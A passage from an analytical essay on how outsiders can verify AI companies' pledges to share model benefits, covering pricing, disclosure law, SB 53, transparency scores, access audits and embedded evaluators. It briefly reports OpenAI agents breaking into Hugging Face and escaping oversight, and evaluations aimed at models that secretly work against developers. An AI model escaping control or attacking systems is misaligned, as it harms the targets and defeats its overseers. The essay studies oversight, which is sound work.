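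The quality requirement largely determines the cost. Suppose the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 in each exchange. At current list prices, 30 exchanges a day would cost $3.83 per person per year on GPT-6 Luna and $307 on GPT-6.2 Astra. If about 5 billion people qualified for the allowance and all used it fully, the total would be about $19 billion a year with Luna and $1.5 trillion with Astra. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, and most people would use less than their full allowance. The original wording doesn't show which of these promises OpenAI meant to make.

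The penalty also has to exceed what the company would save by breaking its promise. If people used a tenth of their allowance on Luna, the service would cost about $480 million a quarter at list prices, so a $100 million penalty would be too small.

The rewritten pledge leaves out the two billion people without internet access and no longer lets people use the model "in whatever way they choose". It also replaces "AGI" with a test score, which OpenAI could raise by training for the test. The allowance of 30 short exchanges may be worth little by 2029, when one useful job might take an AI agent hours of work. Altman and Pachocki could fairly reply that they were describing an ambition, which people need before they can write a contract. That is a good defence of their sentence as a goal, but it also means that nobody should count it as a commitment.

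### Who holds the evidence

Outsiders can check some kinds of sharing much more easily than others.

| Means of sharing | What anyone can see | What only the company knows | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The files, the licence and the release date | The test results behind a decision to publish or withhold | A promised model that nobody can download, or a narrower licence than promised |
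| Tiered access | The admission rules and any published membership totals | Who applied, who was refused and why | Similar applicants getting different answers |
| Delay | The dates of announcement and public release | The date of first internal use and the state of the safeguards | The restriction continuing after its stated end |
| Price | Price lists, and the limits that a test account runs into | The cost of each answer, and use by country and income | Test accounts that cost more or offer less than promised |
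| Money | Filings, tax returns and grant announcements | Spending plans and unannounced gifts | A payment date passing without a payment |

The release of weights is the easiest to check, because outsiders can try to download them. Free access is harder to check, because a company can switch free users to a smaller model with the same name without telling them. An outsider can detect this by giving a free account the same set of questions every month and comparing the scores.

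Tiered access and delay are the hardest for outsiders to check. They are also the measures that companies justify on safety grounds, so the public has the least evidence where it most needs to trust the companies' reasons.

### What investors and tax officials receive

A company that sells shares to the American public must file a prospectus, and investors can sue if it misstates or omits something important. The risk of a lawsuit makes companies careful, which probably explains why Anthropic describes the founders' 80% pledge as revocable in its filing. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

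Investors can't enforce every statement in a prospectus, though. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but ABC News points out that it was not legally binding. Disclosure rules also cover what matters to investors, so a company has to disclose a large loss but not how many hospitals it turned away from a security programme.

Delaware requires public benefit corporations, unlike ordinary companies, to send their stockholders a statement at least every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit. The statement must give the objectives the board set, the standards it chose for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The law doesn't require the company to publish the statement or use an outside standard, although the company may commit itself to both. Now that Anthropic's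 shares trade publicly, anyone who buys one should be able to read its statement.

Only stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, and they generally need 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic, 2% would have cost about $28 billion at the offering price, so the lower threshold that came with listing made such a lawsuit much more feasible. But the people the company promises to benefit have no right to sue as beneficiaries, and courts give directors a lot of latitude if they honestly tried to balance the interests.

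Charities have to publish more about their money. The OpenAI Foundation's tax return shows its assets and grants, and Willison notes that the mission statement on it has legal weight because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its purpose. But the 2025 return became public only in December 2026. On that schedule, a full account of a grant made in January 2026 would become public almost two years later.

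Anthropic's fund isn't a charity, so it doesn't have to file such a return. If the founders or employees give through donor-advised funds, the charity running those accounts reports its grants without saying which donor's money paid for each. An outsider could then confirm that a founder had given away the shares, but couldn't trace the money to a particular clinic or school.

### What the attorneys general can see

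OpenAI also has obligations to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed its 2025 restructuring. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general is therefore the closest thing people in Kenya or Brazil have to a legal representative in OpenAI's affairs, though they didn't choose her and can't remove her.

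California's Attorney General can meet senior people from OpenAI every quarter and members of the nonprofit's mission committee twice a year. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations and its progress towards its mission. The office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major changes such as a new controlling owner. A San Francisco court settles disputes under the agreement.

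The only document the public gets is a report that OpenAI must publish at least once a year, demonstrating "its progress toward its mission". The first was due about a year after the restructuring. The agreement doesn't otherwise specify what the report must contain, so OpenAI could fill it with success stories. Delaware's published list of conditions doesn't include a public report.

On the OpenAI Charter, however, Delaware's list goes further than California's agreement, because it has the company use the Charter's principles as well as publish them. That strengthens Not For Private Gain's argument that the promise to stop competing with a safer rival still binds OpenAI.

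The best evidence about how OpenAI's safety oversight works came from testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. OpenAI hasn't published the dates, models or reasons, so outsiders can't judge how well the committee has used its power.

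Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI hasn't explained what counts as a "safety and security" issue. If the term covers decisions about who may use a restricted cyber model, the agreement with California requires directors to ignore revenue when making them. Otherwise, directors can set the same restriction partly to make money. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the relevant contract.

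### Safety laws and the reward for vagueness

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use and a summary of their risk assessments. They must report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is very little for a company the size of Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026, based on Lévesque's revenue figure of $33.2 billion.

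The law lets outsiders catch a company breaking its own framework, because they can compare the framework with what the company publishes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that a watchdog, the Midas Project, had done this for OpenAI's Astra models. The group alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over a model, and hadn't done so. The Midas Project couldn't have made this comparison if the framework had been vaguer.

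A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less, so it needs to set a minimum for what they must promise. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European rules. Not For Private Gain found it weaker than OpenAI's older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The older policy provides for outside testing and covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input and mostly covers models it releases. Only a breach of the newer document carries penalties under SB 53.

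Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI opposed SB 53 but changed its position after its models broke into Hugging Face. The safeguards OpenAI asked for in August included independent audits.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models agree to assess severe risks, usually with independent evaluators, and to send detailed reports to the AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. Like SB 53, the code deals with whether a model is dangerous and doesn't require a company to show that it shares the model's benefits or that a restriction is no wider than it needs to be.

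Older laws against misleading the public may matter more. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The case relies on California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not on the 2025 agreement. If the state wins, making specific false claims about safety will become riskier. A company that says only that it works for the benefit of humanity will still face little risk, because hardly anyone could prove that false.

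### Transparency scores

Rankings can put pressure on companies that no law covers. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), came out in December and gives 13 companies a mean score of 41, down 17 points in a year. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

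The fall is partly due to the researchers raising the standard for several indicators and adding new ones. But companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, and the researchers had to compile Anthropic's information themselves. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, since the industry as a whole has little incentive either way.

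The index also shows that a developer can release open weights without being very transparent. The five developers with open weights scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but two of the five, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored only 32 and 26.

The most useful indicators of benefit-sharing are who uses a model and how it affects them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists use after release among the areas where companies disclose least, along with training data and computing. A high score would show only that a company discloses a lot, since a company could publish full details of a programme open only to banks.

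### Caution or commercial interest

Lévesque compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three ultimately resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. That is hard to prove or refute from a company's restrictions, because the same restriction often serves both safety and profit. A company may also delay a release because US officials asked it to, and outsiders may not know this because the government's testing framework is unpublished.

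Evidence helps outsiders tell a cautious company from an opportunistic one only if the two would behave differently. Suppose an outsider thinks both are equally likely and finds a test that cautious companies pass 80% of the time and opportunistic ones 20%. If a company passes, the odds that it is cautious rise to 4 to 1. If it passes a second, independent test of the same quality, they rise to 16 to 1. Announcing a restriction barely changes the odds, since both kinds of company would do it.

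Restrictions that cost the company money are better evidence of a safety motive. OpenAI paused some of its own training and testing when Astra approached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The pause slowed the company's next product and didn't stop any customer from going to a competitor. But OpenAI was also under heavy criticism for the Hugging Face break-in at the time, so it may have been protecting its reputation. Safety can't explain the surcharge on GPT-6 Cyber, because only vetted customers pay it.

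Most decisions to restrict AI are probably motivated by both safety and profit, and auditors can't directly observe a board's motives. It is more useful for them to check whether the restriction is as narrow as the danger requires. If it is, the company's profit from it hardly matters, but a broader restriction shuts people out unnecessarily even when the company means well.

### Tests for a restriction

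The simplest check is to compare the restricted model's score with the scores of models anyone can already use, which requires those scores and the name of the test to be published. Attackers learn little from a score if the questions stay secret. Anthropic ran a good check of this kind on the US government's restriction when it reran the disputed Fable 5 tasks on other models. Companies have less reason to publish a comparison that undermines their own restriction, and they can choose whichever test makes their model look most dangerous. They should therefore name the test before they know the result.

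Outsiders could count applications to see who gets turned away, but they would also need the reason for each refusal to tell whether a company applies its rules evenly. Suppose a company approves 31 of 100 applicants that sell competing security tools (31%) and 173 of 300 others (58%). The gap could come from favouritism, or from a larger share of competitors failing the published criteria. If only 40 of the competitors and 240 of the others met the criteria, and the company approved 28 and 170 of them respectively, the approval rates among qualified applicants would be 70% and 71%. The company would then have applied its rules evenly, though the rules themselves could still put competitors at a disadvantage.

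An auditor can also send test applications for access, as economists have long done with employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study in which they sent nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with white-sounding names got about 50% more replies than those with Black-sounding names. An auditor could do the same with pairs of security teams that differ mainly in size or country. If a company approved 60% of large organisations and 40% of equally qualified small ones, the auditor would need about 95 applications of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 of each, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

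Because OpenAI and Anthropic check identities, an auditor can't test their vetting by inventing a Ghanaian hospital. It would have to recruit real organisations or get the company to agree in advance to tests at unannounced times. Tests agreed with the company could also include applicants with convincing but false stories, to measure how many attackers the vetting lets through. If a company refuses many honest applicants and admits most of the false ones, its restriction shuts out many legitimate users while protecting hardly anyone.

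An expiry condition also helps outsiders judge a company's motives. A company worried about misuse loses little by agreeing to widen vetted access once an open model catches up, while one that mostly values exclusivity would lose what it wanted to keep. Refusing to set any condition would therefore be some evidence, though not conclusive, that a company mostly values exclusivity.

Nobody appears to have published an audit of this kind. Neither company has published how many applications it refused or why, and no results from test applications are public.

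### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have begun to work inside the companies, but on safety rather than on how benefits are shared. In September 2026, leaders of frontier developers called for embedded evaluators, who get access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture that month, and in October it gave such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

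METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an early example of such an audit. It draws on a private version of the report and other non-public data. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders could not have raised that disagreement from the public version alone.

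The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of what outsiders can check. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep back confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much is missing. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge which is right without seeing it.

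How to keep evaluators independent is also unsettled. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reasons to stay on good terms with developers. A levy on all frontier developers, paid out by an independent body, would make it harder for a company to reward a lenient evaluator.

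Evaluators could adapt their methods to access decisions without much difficulty. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer states specific safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo Research designed this method to address the risk that models secretly work against their developers. A developer could also claim that no public model matched the restricted one on a named test, or that it applied the same access criteria to competitors as to everyone else. The evaluators would report whether each claim was true, false or impossible to settle.

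### What the companies need to keep secret

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Applicants need protection too, because a public list of organisations that have just asked for help with security would help attackers choose targets.

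These reasons for secrecy apply strongly to descriptions of how someone defeated a safeguard, and quite strongly to training methods, but only weakly to most of what an access audit would publish. The number of small European companies that applied in a quarter doesn't help anyone write an exploit or build a competing model. An AI company could leave out any group with fewer than ten applicants, so that nobody could identify them, and give reasons for refusal in broad categories, such as "could not confirm identity".

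Confidential auditing works well for the remaining secrets, as long as the evaluator can publish its conclusion and any disagreement. It works less well when the company alone decides what to remove, because the company can label embarrassing evidence "commercially sensitive". A regulator or judge who could read the full version would discourage that. SB 53 has a modest form of this safeguard. Developers who redact the documents it requires must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Those documents don't include records of who applied for access to a restricted model and why the company refused them.
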